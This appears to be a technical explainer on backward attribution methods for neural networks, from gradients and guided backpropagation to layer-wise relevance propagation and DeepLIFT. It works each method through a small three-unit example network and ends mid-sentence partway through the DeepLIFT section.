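# Backward attribution in neural networks with fixed, softened and learned gates

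## How a backward pass assigns credit to inputs

Backward attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network by assigning a number to each input. They start from the output, such as the score for the class "dog" in an image classifier, and carry a signal back through the layers to the inputs, which may be the pixels of a photograph or the word pieces in a language model's prompt. At the nonlinear layers, they multiply the signal by factors called gates. A gate of 0 stops the signal at a unit, a gate of 1 passes it unchanged, and a value in between weakens it. The oldest methods set each gate to 0 or 1 by a fixed formula. Later methods soften the gates, and some learn them through training.

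### Credit for a single prediction

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) describes attribution as assigning credit or blame to the input features. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines it formally. A network takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_N) and produces one score per class. For a chosen class, the attribution is a list of N numbers, each the contribution of one feature to that class's score. Arranged in the shape of the input, these numbers form an attribution map, usually shown as a heatmap with red for features that raise the score and blue for features that lower it.

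Such a map concerns one prediction on one input. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is also only a mask over the input, which the viewer has to turn into a statement such as "the network relied on the ears". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is the change in the prediction when someone intervenes on a feature. Attribution scores measure causal effect only under assumptions about how the data arose, and papers rarely state those assumptions.

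The most direct way to score a feature is to remove it and run the network again. Ancona and colleagues use a simple form of this called occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records the drop in the network's output. Occlusion needs one run per feature, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Some methods of this type take hours on a single image.

A backward pass avoids the repetition. An input's influence on the output is a sum over all the paths that connect them, and each path contributes the product of the weights and of the slopes of the nonlinearities along it. There are far too many paths to list, but they share the segments nearest the output, so the pass computes each hidden unit's effect on the output once and reuses it for every unit that feeds into that hidden unit. One forward run, which stores the activations, and one backward run are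 therefore enough to score all inputs. The explanation signal is the quantity that travels backward, and a layer's incoming signal is the explanation signal that reaches it from the layer above.

### A network as weights and gates

Much of the early work concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU forms a weighted sum of its inputs, the pre-activation z, and outputs max(0, z). That output is the same as z times a gate, 1[z > 0], which equals 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For a whole layer with weight matrix W and input x, the outputs are

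h = G W x,

where G is a diagonal matrix that holds the layer's gates. Without bias terms, a network with two hidden layers and output weights w is

f(x) = wᵀ G₂ W₂ G₁ W₁ x.

*Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) writes out a network with three hidden layers in the same way and adds the biases.

The gates depend on x, so f is not linear. But unless some pre-activation is exactly 0, a small enough change in x flips none of the gates, and while they stay as they are, f is a product of constant matrices with x at the end. The gradient of f, the list of its partial derivatives with respect to the inputs, is the transpose of whatever stands in front of x:

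∇f(x) = W₁ᵀ G₁ W₂ᵀ G₂ w.

This formula, read from right to left, describes the backward pass. The pass starts with the output weights w, multiplies them by the gates of the upper layer, multiplies the result by that layer's transposed weights, and repeats both steps at the layer below. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) gives the formula for any number of layers. The formula also covers convolutional layers, since a convolution is a matrix multiplication.

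### Gradient and gradient times input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this gradient to explain an image classifier. They began from a linear score, in which the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network's score is not linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it near a given image by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. To draw the map, they took the absolute value of the gradient and kept the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel. They used the raw class score rather than the softmax probability, because a probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall.

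They then used the maps to place boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their top-5 error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry, but their network was trained only on class labels, without boxes. So large gradients tend to fall on the object, although a colour-based segmentation step also contributed to the result, and finding the object does not show how the network used it.

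The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, which can differ sharply from how much each input contributes. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments, x₁ and x₂, and a final capital of 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into x₂. But if someone has put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, then x₁ accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and x₂ for only $10,000. These amounts are gradient times input, which is each partial derivative multiplied by the value of its input.

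Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) reported in *Not Just a Black Box* that, for deep networks, multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improves the look of saliency maps. They interpreted the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Ancona and colleagues caution that some of the extra sharpness may come from the image itself, since it is one of the two factors being multiplied.

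### A three-unit network

A network small enough to work by hand shows each step. It has two inputs, three ReLUs and no biases. The pre-activations are x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + x₂, and the output is f = h₁ − 2h₂ + h₃, where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the outputs of the three units. For the input x = (2, 1), the forward and backward passes give these values:

| Unit | Weights on (x₁, x₂) | Pre-activation | Unit's output | Incoming signal | Gate | Signal after the gate |
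|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 3 − 2 + 0 = 1. The signals arriving at the units in the backward pass are the output weights (1, −2, 1), and the gates (1, 1, 0) block the signal at unit 3. The gradient for each input is the sum of the remaining signals, weighted by that input's connections to the units. This sum is 1 − 2 = −1 for x₁ and 1 + 2 = 3 for x₂, so the gradient is (−1, 3). Multiplying the gradient by the input elementwise gives (−2, 3). By these scores, x₁ contributes negatively to the output and x₂ positively.

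Occlusion matches gradient times input for x₂ but not for x₁. Setting x₂ to zero lowers the output from 1 to −2, a drop of 3, which equals the score of x₂. Setting x₁ to zero raises the output by only 1, from 1 to 2, whereas gradient times input predicts a rise of 2. The results differ because unit 2 shuts and unit 3 opens at x₁ = 1, halfway to zero, and the gradient at (2, 1) contains no information about what happens beyond that point.

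### Conservation

The scores −2 and 3 add up to 1, the output of the network. An attribution method satisfies conservation when the scores in every layer add up to the output being explained. This also holds at the hidden layer of the three-unit network, where multiplying each unit's output by its incoming signal gives 3, −2 and 0, which add up to 1. Sarpong and Commey state conservation as an axiom that neighbouring layers must have equal totals, which implies that the input scores add up to the output. The weaker requirement that only the input scores add up to the output has several names, including completeness, summation to delta and efficiency. For methods that compare the input with a baseline input, the scores must instead add up to the difference between the two outputs.

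In every ReLU network without biases, the gradient-times-input attributions sum to the output. This follows from the matrix form, where f(x) is a row of coefficients times x and that row is the gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, derive the same result from a scaling property. Multiplying the input by a positive factor k multiplies every pre-activation by k, so no gate flips and the output is also multiplied by k. Differentiating f(kx) = k f(x) with respect to k, at k = 1, gives ∇f(x)·x = f(x).

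Gradient times input is complete whenever the function is linear along the straight line from zero to the input. Sarpong and Commey write that f itself must be linear, which is too strict. The three-unit network meets the weaker condition but is not linear, since its outputs for (2, 0) and (0, 1) are −2 and 2, which add up to 0, while its output for (2, 1) is 1. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) builds on the weaker condition to speed up Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a line from a baseline to the input and normally needs many backward passes. In a network without biases and with zero as the baseline, a single pass of gradient times input gives the same scores.

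Biases break the sum. Srinivas and Fleuret show that the missing part is exactly the gradient with respect to the biases, times the biases:

f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b.

The bias part can account for the whole output. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU outputs 0, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the outer bias. The gradient is also 0, so gradient times input gives the only input a score of 0. In practice, the running averages in batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations, also act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these are often much larger than the explicit biases. The input scores may therefore miss a good part of the class score on many pretrained classifiers.

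Redistributing the bias part over the inputs can make the attributions change even where the network's linear function does not. A linear function of N inputs has N weights and a bias, or N + 1 numbers, while an attribution map has only N. Srinivas and Fleuret use this mismatch to prove that no attribution map can, in general, both account for the full output and stay constant wherever the network applies the same linear function. The plain gradient stays constant in this way. Integrated Gradients accounts for the output, but in their two-input example it ranks the inputs differently at points where the network computes the same linear function.

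### What changes when the gate changes

In the chain rule, the gate at a ReLU is the slope of the nonlinearity. Ancona and colleagues observe that one can replace this slope with another function g(z) and run the same backward pass. In a standard software library, this takes a few lines of code that override the gradient of the activation function. The forward pass and the prediction do not change.

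One reason for such a change is that a closed gate can hide inputs that affect the output. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network in which two inputs keep a ReLU inactive, holding the output at 0.1 instead of 0.5, yet both inputs receive a gradient of zero. Another reason is stability, since a slight change in the input can abruptly remove or restore whole parts of an explanation when gates are either 0 or 1, as Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) point out in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*.

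The methods that followed differ in what determines the gate, what values it can take, and how widely each value applies. In the plain gradient, the sign of z determines the gate. The deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus, an early visualisation method, uses the sign of the incoming signal instead, as Simonyan and colleagues noted. Guided backpropagation requires both signs to be positive. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the signal at a unit in proportion to what each of the unit's inputs contributed. In other methods, the gate depends on parameters trained on either one input or a whole dataset.

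A hard gate has a value of either 0 or 1. A soft gate varies continuously, usually between 0 and 1, so a unit just below its threshold still passes part of the signal. A learned gate gets its value or formula from optimisation, and it may be hard or soft.

How widely a gate is shared matters most in convolutional layers, which apply one filter at every position of an image. The plain gradient computes a separate gate at each position for each image. A learned gate can instead use one value for a filter at all positions, or one set of values for all inputs. PatternNet uses a related kind of sharing. As Sixt and colleagues describe it, the method replaces the weights in the backward pass with directions estimated once from data. Sharing leaves fewer values to fit, but a shared value cannot adapt to each image.

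In the three-unit network, changing the backward gate of unit 3 from 0 to ½ changes the explanation but not the prediction. The signals after the gates become 1, −2 and ½, the signal at the inputs becomes (−1.5, 3.5), and multiplying by the input gives scores of (−3, 3.5). These scores add up to 0.5 while the network's output is still 1, so conservation no longer holds. Satkiewicz and colleagues stress the benefit that softening the backward gates leaves the classifier's decision boundary unchanged. However, the classifier's accuracy is also the same under every backward gate, so it can't be used to detect a badly chosen one.

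## Fixed on-off gates at ReLU units

The first methods to change the backward gate at a ReLU kept it hard and changed only the condition that opens it. Let z again be a unit's pre-activation, a its output and R the incoming signal. Four rules then give the following signals below the unit:

| Rule | Signal after the gate | The gate opens when |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | R · 1[z > 0] | the unit was active in the forward pass |
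| Deconvnet | R · 1[R > 0] | the incoming signal is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | R · 1[z > 0] · 1[R > 0] | both hold |
| RectGrad | R · 1[a·R > τ] | the output times the incoming signal exceeds a threshold τ |

### From reconstruction to explanation

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used the deconvnet to see which pattern in an image had caused a given activation in a hidden layer, rather than to explain class scores. They ran the image through the network, set all activations in the chosen layer to zero except one, and passed that one back through the layers to the pixels. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region and discards its position, so the forward pass recorded these positions as "switches" and the backward pass used them to put the values back in place. Zeiler and Fergus also applied a ReLU to the backward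 signal at each layer, reasoning that the forward feature maps are never negative and a valid reconstruction of them should not be either. This justification does not refer to a unit's effect on the output.

Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet with the gradient step by step and found that they differ only in the gate at the ReLU. Both convolve with flipped filters, and the deconvnet's switches match the gradient of max-pooling.

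Zeiler and Fergus used the reconstructions to debug an earlier ImageNet classifier. They saw artefacts in its second layer, so they reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2, and the resulting network was more accurate. They also slid a grey square over a few test images. When the square covered the structure that the deconvnet had shown for a feature map, activity in that map dropped sharply, so in these examples the reconstruction located what excited the feature.

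Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) because they had trained a network without max-pooling. The deconvnet had no switches to use in that network and failed to produce recognisable structure from the higher layers. They explained that higher units respond to many different patterns, so a reconstruction needs information from the particular image. Guided backpropagation gets that information from the forward ReLU gates, which it adds to the deconvnet's rule. It still zeroes negative backward signals, because a negative signal marks a unit that lowers the activation under study. When they inserted max-pooling after training to obtain switches, guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without them. It also gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet on a network that had max-pooling from the start. They judged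 all of these comparisons by eye.

### What each rule silences

In the three-unit network at x = (2, 1), the incoming signals are 1, −2 and 1, and only units 1 and 2 are active. The rules then give:

| Rule | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Signal at (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −2 | 0 | (−1, 3) |
| Deconvnet | 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 2) |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) |

The gradient method sets the backward signal to zero at unit 3, because that unit is inactive. The deconvnet passes the signal through unit 3 but sets it to zero at unit 2, because unit 2 lowers the output. Guided backpropagation sets the signal to zero at both units.

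The score of x₁ changes sign because x₁ raises the output at a rate of 1 through unit 1 and lowers it at a rate of 2 through unit 2. The gradient is the sum of these rates, −1, while guided backpropagation drops unit 2 and gives +1. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 lowers the output from 1 to 0.9, so the positive score has the wrong sign. The deconvnet's score is 0 because unit 3 contributes −1 and cancels the +1 from unit 1, although a small change in x₁ has no effect through unit 3.

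The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) warns that neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation can capture features that count against a prediction. Both rules also lose some of the evidence for it. The gradient gives x₂ a score of 3, mostly through unit 2, which lowers the output and which x₂ suppresses. Guided backpropagation blocks unit 2, so the score of x₂ falls to 1. Neither rule satisfies conservation, since the output is 1 but the scores multiplied by the input add up to 2 for the deconvnet and 3 for guided backpropagation.

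### Why the maps look sharp

Guided backpropagation maps of a photograph show crisp outlines where gradient maps show scattered dots, but they hardly change when computed for a different class. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, traced both properties to the backward pass partly recovering the input image.

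Their analysis starts from an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. All weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Take one patch y of the image, the small region that a filter covers at one position. Filter i has weights wᵢ, and the class score gives its output at that position a weight vᵢ. Guided backpropagation sends the patch the sum

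Σᵢ max(0, vᵢ) · 1[wᵢ·y > 0] · wᵢ.

The forward gate selects the filters that point less than 90 degrees away from y. Their components in other directions are positive as often as negative and cancel over many filters, but their components along y are all positive and add up. The backward gate leaves only positive multipliers, so nothing reverses these components. If the weights have standard deviation c, the average term is

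E[max(0, v)] · E[w · 1[w·y > 0]] = (c²/2π) · y/‖y‖,

which points along the patch itself. Put together, the patches approximate the image. The class enters only through the vᵢ, and their average after the backward gate is the same for every class.

This result requires both gates. Under the gradient rule, the vᵢ keep their random signs and the sum averages to zero, which leaves noise. Under the deconvnet rule, inactive filters contribute too, and the wᵢ average to zero. A max-pooling layer changes the outcome for the deconvnet because it mostly selects positions where a filter's output is positive, which approximates the missing forward gate. Nie and colleagues suggest that the imperfect approximation causes the texture-like patterns in deconvnet maps.

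The argument also holds only when there are many filters relative to their size. For 3×3 filters on three colour channels, about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, each unit's "patch" is the whole image, so the number required is impractically large. Experiments on a photograph of a tabby cat were consistent with this. In an untrained convolutional network with 256 filters, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, though the deconvnet also did once max-pooling was added. In a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, every method produced noise. Even with the image reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and 70,000 hidden units, the guided map was worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

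Trained weights are not independent Gaussian draws, so the proof does not carry over directly. Nie and colleagues argue that trained filters cover only a small part of the space of possible patches. Patches that activate no filter, such as those without edges, are missing from the recovered image, so the recovery is only partial. To explain why the class still makes little difference, they compare two neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, and find nearly identical histograms of weights. They infer that all neurons in that layer send back almost the same map. This inference is weak because a histogram does not show which connection has which weight, so two neurons with the same histogram can send back different maps.

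Their tests on the trained VGG-16 are better evidence. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. They also made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a busby, a fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two stayed almost the same. Guided maps also barely changed when the fully connected layers had random weights, which shows a loss of dependence on later layers. Sixt and colleagues found the same loss in the deconvnet and RectGrad.

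*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) takes a more favourable view. It groups guided backpropagation, RectGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation under one "negative filtering rule". It accepts that the rule aligns the signal with the input, but argues that this alignment captures the information key to the decision. The two accounts partly agree, since the patches that survive in a trained network are ones its filters respond to. But if the map is nearly the same for "panda" and "busby", it cannot explain why the network predicted one rather than the other.

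### A threshold on each unit's contribution

RectGrad, short for Rectified Gradient, raises the threshold for passing a signal back through a ReLU. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) proposed that gradient maps are noisy because irrelevant features also activate ReLUs, and every active unit passes its signal on. They trained a network on small images whose upper left corner they had replaced with random noise, and the gradient was still nonzero there. They took this as proof that gradient maps can be inaccurate. That conclusion is questionable, because an uninformative pixel can still influence a network's output, and a nonzero gradient then correctly reflects that influence.

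RectGrad scores each unit by its output times the backward signal reaching it. The paper illustrates this rule with the function a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ at (3, 2, 1, 0), where the four terms contribute 3, 20, −100 and 0. A threshold on the outputs alone would favour a₁, and one on the signals alone would favour a₄, which contributes nothing. The product favours a₂, which makes the largest positive contribution. At the input, RectGrad multiplies the signal by the pixel values and discards negative results.

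The threshold τ is a percentile of the scores in each layer. With τ = 0, the rule reduces to guided backpropagation followed by the same final step. In the three-unit network, the scores are 3, −2 and 0, so any τ from 0 to just below 3 leaves only unit 1 open and again gives (1, 1). Kim and colleagues similarly found that the maps for large networks barely changed between the 20th and 80th percentiles, probably because most activations are zero and τ stays near zero. They used the 98th percentile for most of their comparisons, so only about the top 2% of units passed.

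They also tested the pixel rankings by replacing pixels with a constant and retraining the network. When they replaced the highest-ranked pixels first, the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was 0.5385 for RectGrad, 0.5504 for guided backpropagation and 0.5562 for a random ranking. These differences are small, but they were larger when the lowest-ranked pixels were replaced first. The area above the curve (lower is better) was then 0.3382 for RectGrad, 0.4270 for guided backpropagation and 0.4438 for the random ranking. So RectGrad was better at identifying pixels that were unnecessary for classification than those that were necessary.

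Kim and colleagues argue that RectGrad escapes the image-recovery analysis because its scores are not Gaussian and its threshold varies by layer. This shows only that the existing proof does not cover RectGrad. Their tests on adversarial images are more direct evidence. Many RectGrad maps changed with the predicted class, although some did not. RectGrad's final multiplication by the input causes a separate problem. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) points out that ImageNet preprocessing centres pixel values around zero, so pixels near zero receive low scores whatever the signal. It recommends leaving the multiplication out.

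### Filtering out adversarial evidence

A hard gate can also protect an explanation that comes from optimisation. In *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) optimise a mask over many backward passes, adjusting it after each one, so that it keeps only the pixels needed for a class or deletes just enough of them to change the prediction. This optimisation can produce adversarial evidence, meaning slight changes to the image that trigger features the original never contained.

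Their filter compares each unit's output on the masked image e with its output on the original x. For a ReLU unit, it multiplies the signal by

1[a(e) ≤ a(x)],

in addition to the usual gradient gate. Once a unit is more active than it was on the original image, the optimisation gains nothing from exciting it further. The filter does not push the activation back down.

In the three-unit network, suppose the mask reduces x₁ from 2 to 0.5. Unit 3, which output 0 on the original input, now outputs 0.5, and the ordinary gradient is (0, 2). The filter blocks unit 3 because its output has increased, and the signal becomes (1, 1).

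To test the filter, Wagner and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet images and tried to build an explanation for a class with no visible evidence in the image, usually the class with the lowest predicted probability. Without the filter, the optimisation succeeded on every image in all four networks. With the filter, it succeeded on 0.2% of images for VGG-16 and on none for the other three networks.

They also deleted pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the class probability fell. On the ResNet-50 classifier, their method scored 0.0644, against 0.1076 for the best of four alternatives (lower is better). Part of this advantage arises because their mask already minimises the class probability through deletion. The comparison included neither the gradient nor guided backpropagation. *HyenaPixel* (2024) later applied the method to convolutional and transformer-based image classifiers,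 but added noise and gradient normalisation as further regularisation.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Guided backpropagation is still used in applied work. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) uses it to find which parts of a heart recording matter to a classifier for a rhythm disorder. Some descriptions of the method still overstate what it does. *A Comparative Study of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) states that the rule passes only "class-relevant features", which conflicts with the class-change tests on VGG-16.

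Guided backpropagation can still score better than the plain gradient on benchmarks. *DeepFaith* (2025) ranked explanation methods on ten faithfulness metrics, with lower ranks being better. On three classifiers of optical coherence tomography scans, a type of medical image, guided backpropagation had mean ranks of 6.5, 7.6 and 12.3, compared with 11.0, 12.8 and 13.2 for the gradient. These results are compatible with the image-recovery analysis because many faithfulness metrics remove or restore pixels and track a single prediction. A map that outlines the main structures can therefore score well even if it would look the same for another class.

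*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes gradient-based maps as useful for rapid inspection and debugging because they need only a few backward passes. It calls for tests that change the input and rerun the model to establish what the model relies on.

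## Relevance rules that divide the signal by contribution

A gate at a ReLU either blocks a unit's signal or passes all of it, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the signal. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to split a classifier's output into one contribution per pixel. Each unit receives relevance from above and distributes it among the units below in proportion to what they contributed to that unit in the forward pass.

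### From the output to the inputs

Let a_j be the output of unit j and w_jk the weight from j to a unit k in the next layer. The contribution of j to k is z_jk = a_j·w_jk, and these contributions, together with the bias, add up to k's pre-activation. If unit k holds relevance R_k, then unit j receives

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_l z_lk) · R_k,

where the sum over l includes the bias. The pass starts with the class score, taken before the softmax, and sets the relevance of all other classes to zero. Relevance already includes the activation, so dividing it by a_j gives a signal comparable to a gradient.

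In the three-unit network at x = (2, 1), the output of 1 is the sum of the units' contributions, 3, −2 and 0, which become their relevances. Unit 1 received 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so it passes back 2 and 1. Unit 2 received 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, which add up to 1, so the inputs' shares are 2 and −1, and the unit's relevance of −2 splits into −4 and 2. The inputs' total relevances are (−2, 3), the same as under gradient times input.

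Shares outside the range from 0 to 1 can make scores much larger than the effect they explain. If x₂ were 1.99, unit 2 would contribute only −0.02 to the output but would send −4 to x₁ and 3.98 to x₂, which nearly cancel. Several variants of the rule reduce this cancellation. The table uses the notation of *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, with small changes. A superscript plus keeps only positive values, and a superscript minus keeps only negative ones.

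| Rule | Share of R_k that goes to unit j | Setting | Scores of (x₁, x₂) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 (basic) | z_jk / Σ_l z_lk | none | (−2, 3) | 1 |
| LRP-ε | z_jk / (ε + Σ_l z_lk) | ε = 1 | (−0.25, 0.875) | 0.625 |
| LRP-γ | a_j(w_jk + γw_jk⁺) / Σ_l a_l(w_lk + γw_lk⁺) | γ = 1 | (1/3, 2/3) | 1 |
| LRP-αβ | α·z_jk⁺/Σ_l z_lk⁺ − β·z_jk⁻/Σ_l z_lk⁻ | α = 2, β = 1 | (2/3, 7/3) | 3 |
| z-plus | z_jk⁺ / Σ_l z_lk⁺ | none | (2/3, 1/3) | 1 |

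The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator, matching the sign of the sum. The constant absorbs relevance where the contributions to a unit are weak or partly cancel each other. With the large value used here, unit 1 keeps three quarters of its relevance and unit 2 keeps only half.

The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive connections. As γ grows, it approaches the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions. The z-plus rule is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. Other alpha-beta settings treat positive and negative contributions separately and require α − β = 1 for conservation, but this condition does not always guarantee it. Unit 1 has no negative contributions, so with α = 2 it passes on twice what it received, and the total rises from 1 to 3.

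Conservation fixes only the sum of the scores, so rules that satisfy it can still divide the output differently. The basic, gamma and z-plus rules all conserve the output here, but the basic rule gives x₁ a negative score and the z-plus rule ranks x₁ above x₂.

Samek and colleagues choose rules by layer. They reserve the basic rule for simple functions, such as those at the very top of a network, because deep networks have "shattered" gradients that vary erratically between nearby inputs. They use the epsilon rule in fully connected layers and the gamma or alpha-beta rule in convolutional layers. The first layer needs its own rule because pixel values can be negative after preprocessing. In max-pooling layers, they assign all relevance to the unit with the largest activation.

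### The gates inside the shares

For the basic rule, dividing relevance by activation turns the formula into

s_j = Σ_k w_jk · (a_k / z_k) · s_k,

where s_j = R_j/a_j and z_k is the pre-activation of k. The factor a_k/z_k is the gate. At a ReLU it equals 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, which is why the basic rule reproduces gradient times input. The epsilon rule changes the gate of an active unit to z_k/(z_k + ε). This gate is soft and closes gradually as the pre-activation approaches zero.

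The z-plus rule combines two gates. One is hard and sits on the connection: it removes every negative weight, provided that the activations below are not negative. The other is soft and sits on the unit. If P_k is the sum of the positive contributions to an active unit and N_k the size of the negative ones, this second gate is

a_k / P_k = (P_k − N_k) / P_k = 1 − N_k/P_k.

The gate is the fraction of the positive input that remains after subtracting the negative input. In the three-unit network, the output receives 3 from unit 1 and −2 from unit 2, so its gate is 1/3. Unit 1 then has a signal of 1/3 and a relevance of 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is divided between its inputs as 2/3 and 1/3. Negative contributions thus affect the strength of the signal, but no relevance passes through them.

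These gates need no training because they are computed entirely from the forward pass. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) points out that a modified gradient pass can implement LRP efficiently and yields scores for hidden units as a by-product.

### A Taylor expansion at every unit

Deep Taylor decomposition offers a justification for several of these rules. A Taylor expansion of a whole network around a distant reference point explains its output poorly, but a single ReLU is linear wherever it is active. As Samek and colleagues describe it, the method treats a unit's relevance as its activation times a constant, R_k = a_k·c_k, and expands that expression around a reference activation vector ã. Unit j then receives

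(a_j − ã_j) · w_jk · c_k.

The choice of reference point ã determines the rule. Placing ã at the origin gives LRP-0, and placing it on the line between the origin and the actual activations gives LRP-ε. For LRP-γ, ã is the point where the pre-activation reaches zero along a line on which inputs with positive weights shrink faster than the others.

The basic rule and the z-plus rule give different results for unit 2 of the three-unit network, which computes x₁ − x₂. For the input (2, 1), the basic rule's reference point is (0, 0). Both inputs differ from it, so each receives a share of the relevance. The z-plus rule's reference point is (1, 1), where x₁ is just low enough to close the unit. Only x₁ differs from this point, so it receives all the relevance. Samek and colleagues regard references closer to the data as better context for an explanation.

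The derivation assumes that c_k is constant, but c_k depends on the activations through the layers above. Samek and colleagues argue that nested sums dilute this dependence. Their argument makes the approximation plausible but does not bound its error. The framework also covers the alpha-beta rule only when α = 1 and β = 0.

### Without the negative contributions

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) also derives the z-plus shares, but from a model of human visual attention. In excitation backprop, a random walk starts at an output unit and moves down one layer at a time. From unit k, it moves to unit j in the layer below with probability proportional to a_j·w_jk if the weight w_jk is positive, and it never follows a negative weight. A unit's score is the probability that the walk visits it. The method assumes that a stronger activation means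 a more confident detection and that activations are never negative, so a unit connected by a negative weight can only inhibit the unit above it.

The resulting map shows what excited the network. In the three-unit network, z-plus gives x₁ twice the score of x₂, even though setting x₁ to zero raises the output and setting x₂ to zero lowers it. Unit 2 carries the evidence against the output but receives no relevance. Changing its output weight from −2 to −0.5 raises the output from 1 to 2.5, yet x₁ still gets two thirds of the total relevance and x₂ one third. Two classes that differ only in their negative weights would therefore get maps with the same relative scores. Sixt and colleagues found a related insensitivity to the later layers in every modified backward rule they analysed except DeepLIFT.

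Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem in a picture of a zebra and an elephant, where the map for "elephant" did not suppress the zebra. Their contrastive version negates the weights of the elephant unit to create a "non-elephant" unit, subtracts that unit's map from the elephant map and keeps the positive part. In the three-unit network, the negated output has a positive weight only on unit 2, whose only positive weight leads to x₁, so its map is (1, 0). Subtracting this from (2/3, 1/3) gives (−1/3, 1/3). The signs now agree with gradient times input, although keeping only the positive part discards the negative score of x₁.

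Experiments give reasons both for and against dropping negative contributions. Ancona and colleagues object that Deep Taylor decomposition assumes an input without negative evidence. In a test on a handwritten digit, removing pixels with negative scores raised the class score, so such evidence exists. But on Inception V3, a much deeper image classifier, all the gradient-based methods in their comparison often got the sign wrong. Samek and colleagues prefer positive contributions in convolutional layers for a similar reason. The separate effect of each pixel is hard to identify there, and a rule that favors positive contributions spreads relevance over groups of pixels. This makes a stable map easier to obtain, but the evidence it leaves out may still be important.

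### Differences from a reference input

DeepLIFT keeps both positive and negative contributions, and attributes the difference between the output and its value on a chosen reference input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network on both inputs and record the change Δ at every unit. The contributions must add up to the change in the output. To compute them, the method uses multipliers, where a multiplier is a unit's contribution divided by its change. Multipliers obey a chain rule like that of derivatives, so one backward pass combines them.

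For a linear layer, the multipliers are the weights. For a nonlinearity y = g(z), the Rescale rule uses

m = Δy / Δz,

the average slope between the reference and the actual pre-activation. This is a soft gate at a ReLU, since it lies between 0 and 1, and it can stay open when the ReLU is closed.

The function y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) has zero gradient at (1, 1) because the ReLU is off, and removing either input alone doesn't change y. With (0, 0) as the reference, the pre-activation falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the gate is ½. Each input gets a score of ½, and the two scores add up to the rise in y from 0 to 1.

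Using a reference also removes jumps in the scores. A ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs zero until x exceeds 10. Just above that point, gradient times input makes x's score jump from zero to slightly more than 10 and gives the bias −10. DeepLIFT's score for x starts from zero and grows with the output.

The reference can change the explanation completely. In the three-unit network, a reference of (0, 0) makes every multiplier equal to the ordinary ReLU gate, and the scores are (−2, 3) again. A reference of (0, 1) gives different gates:

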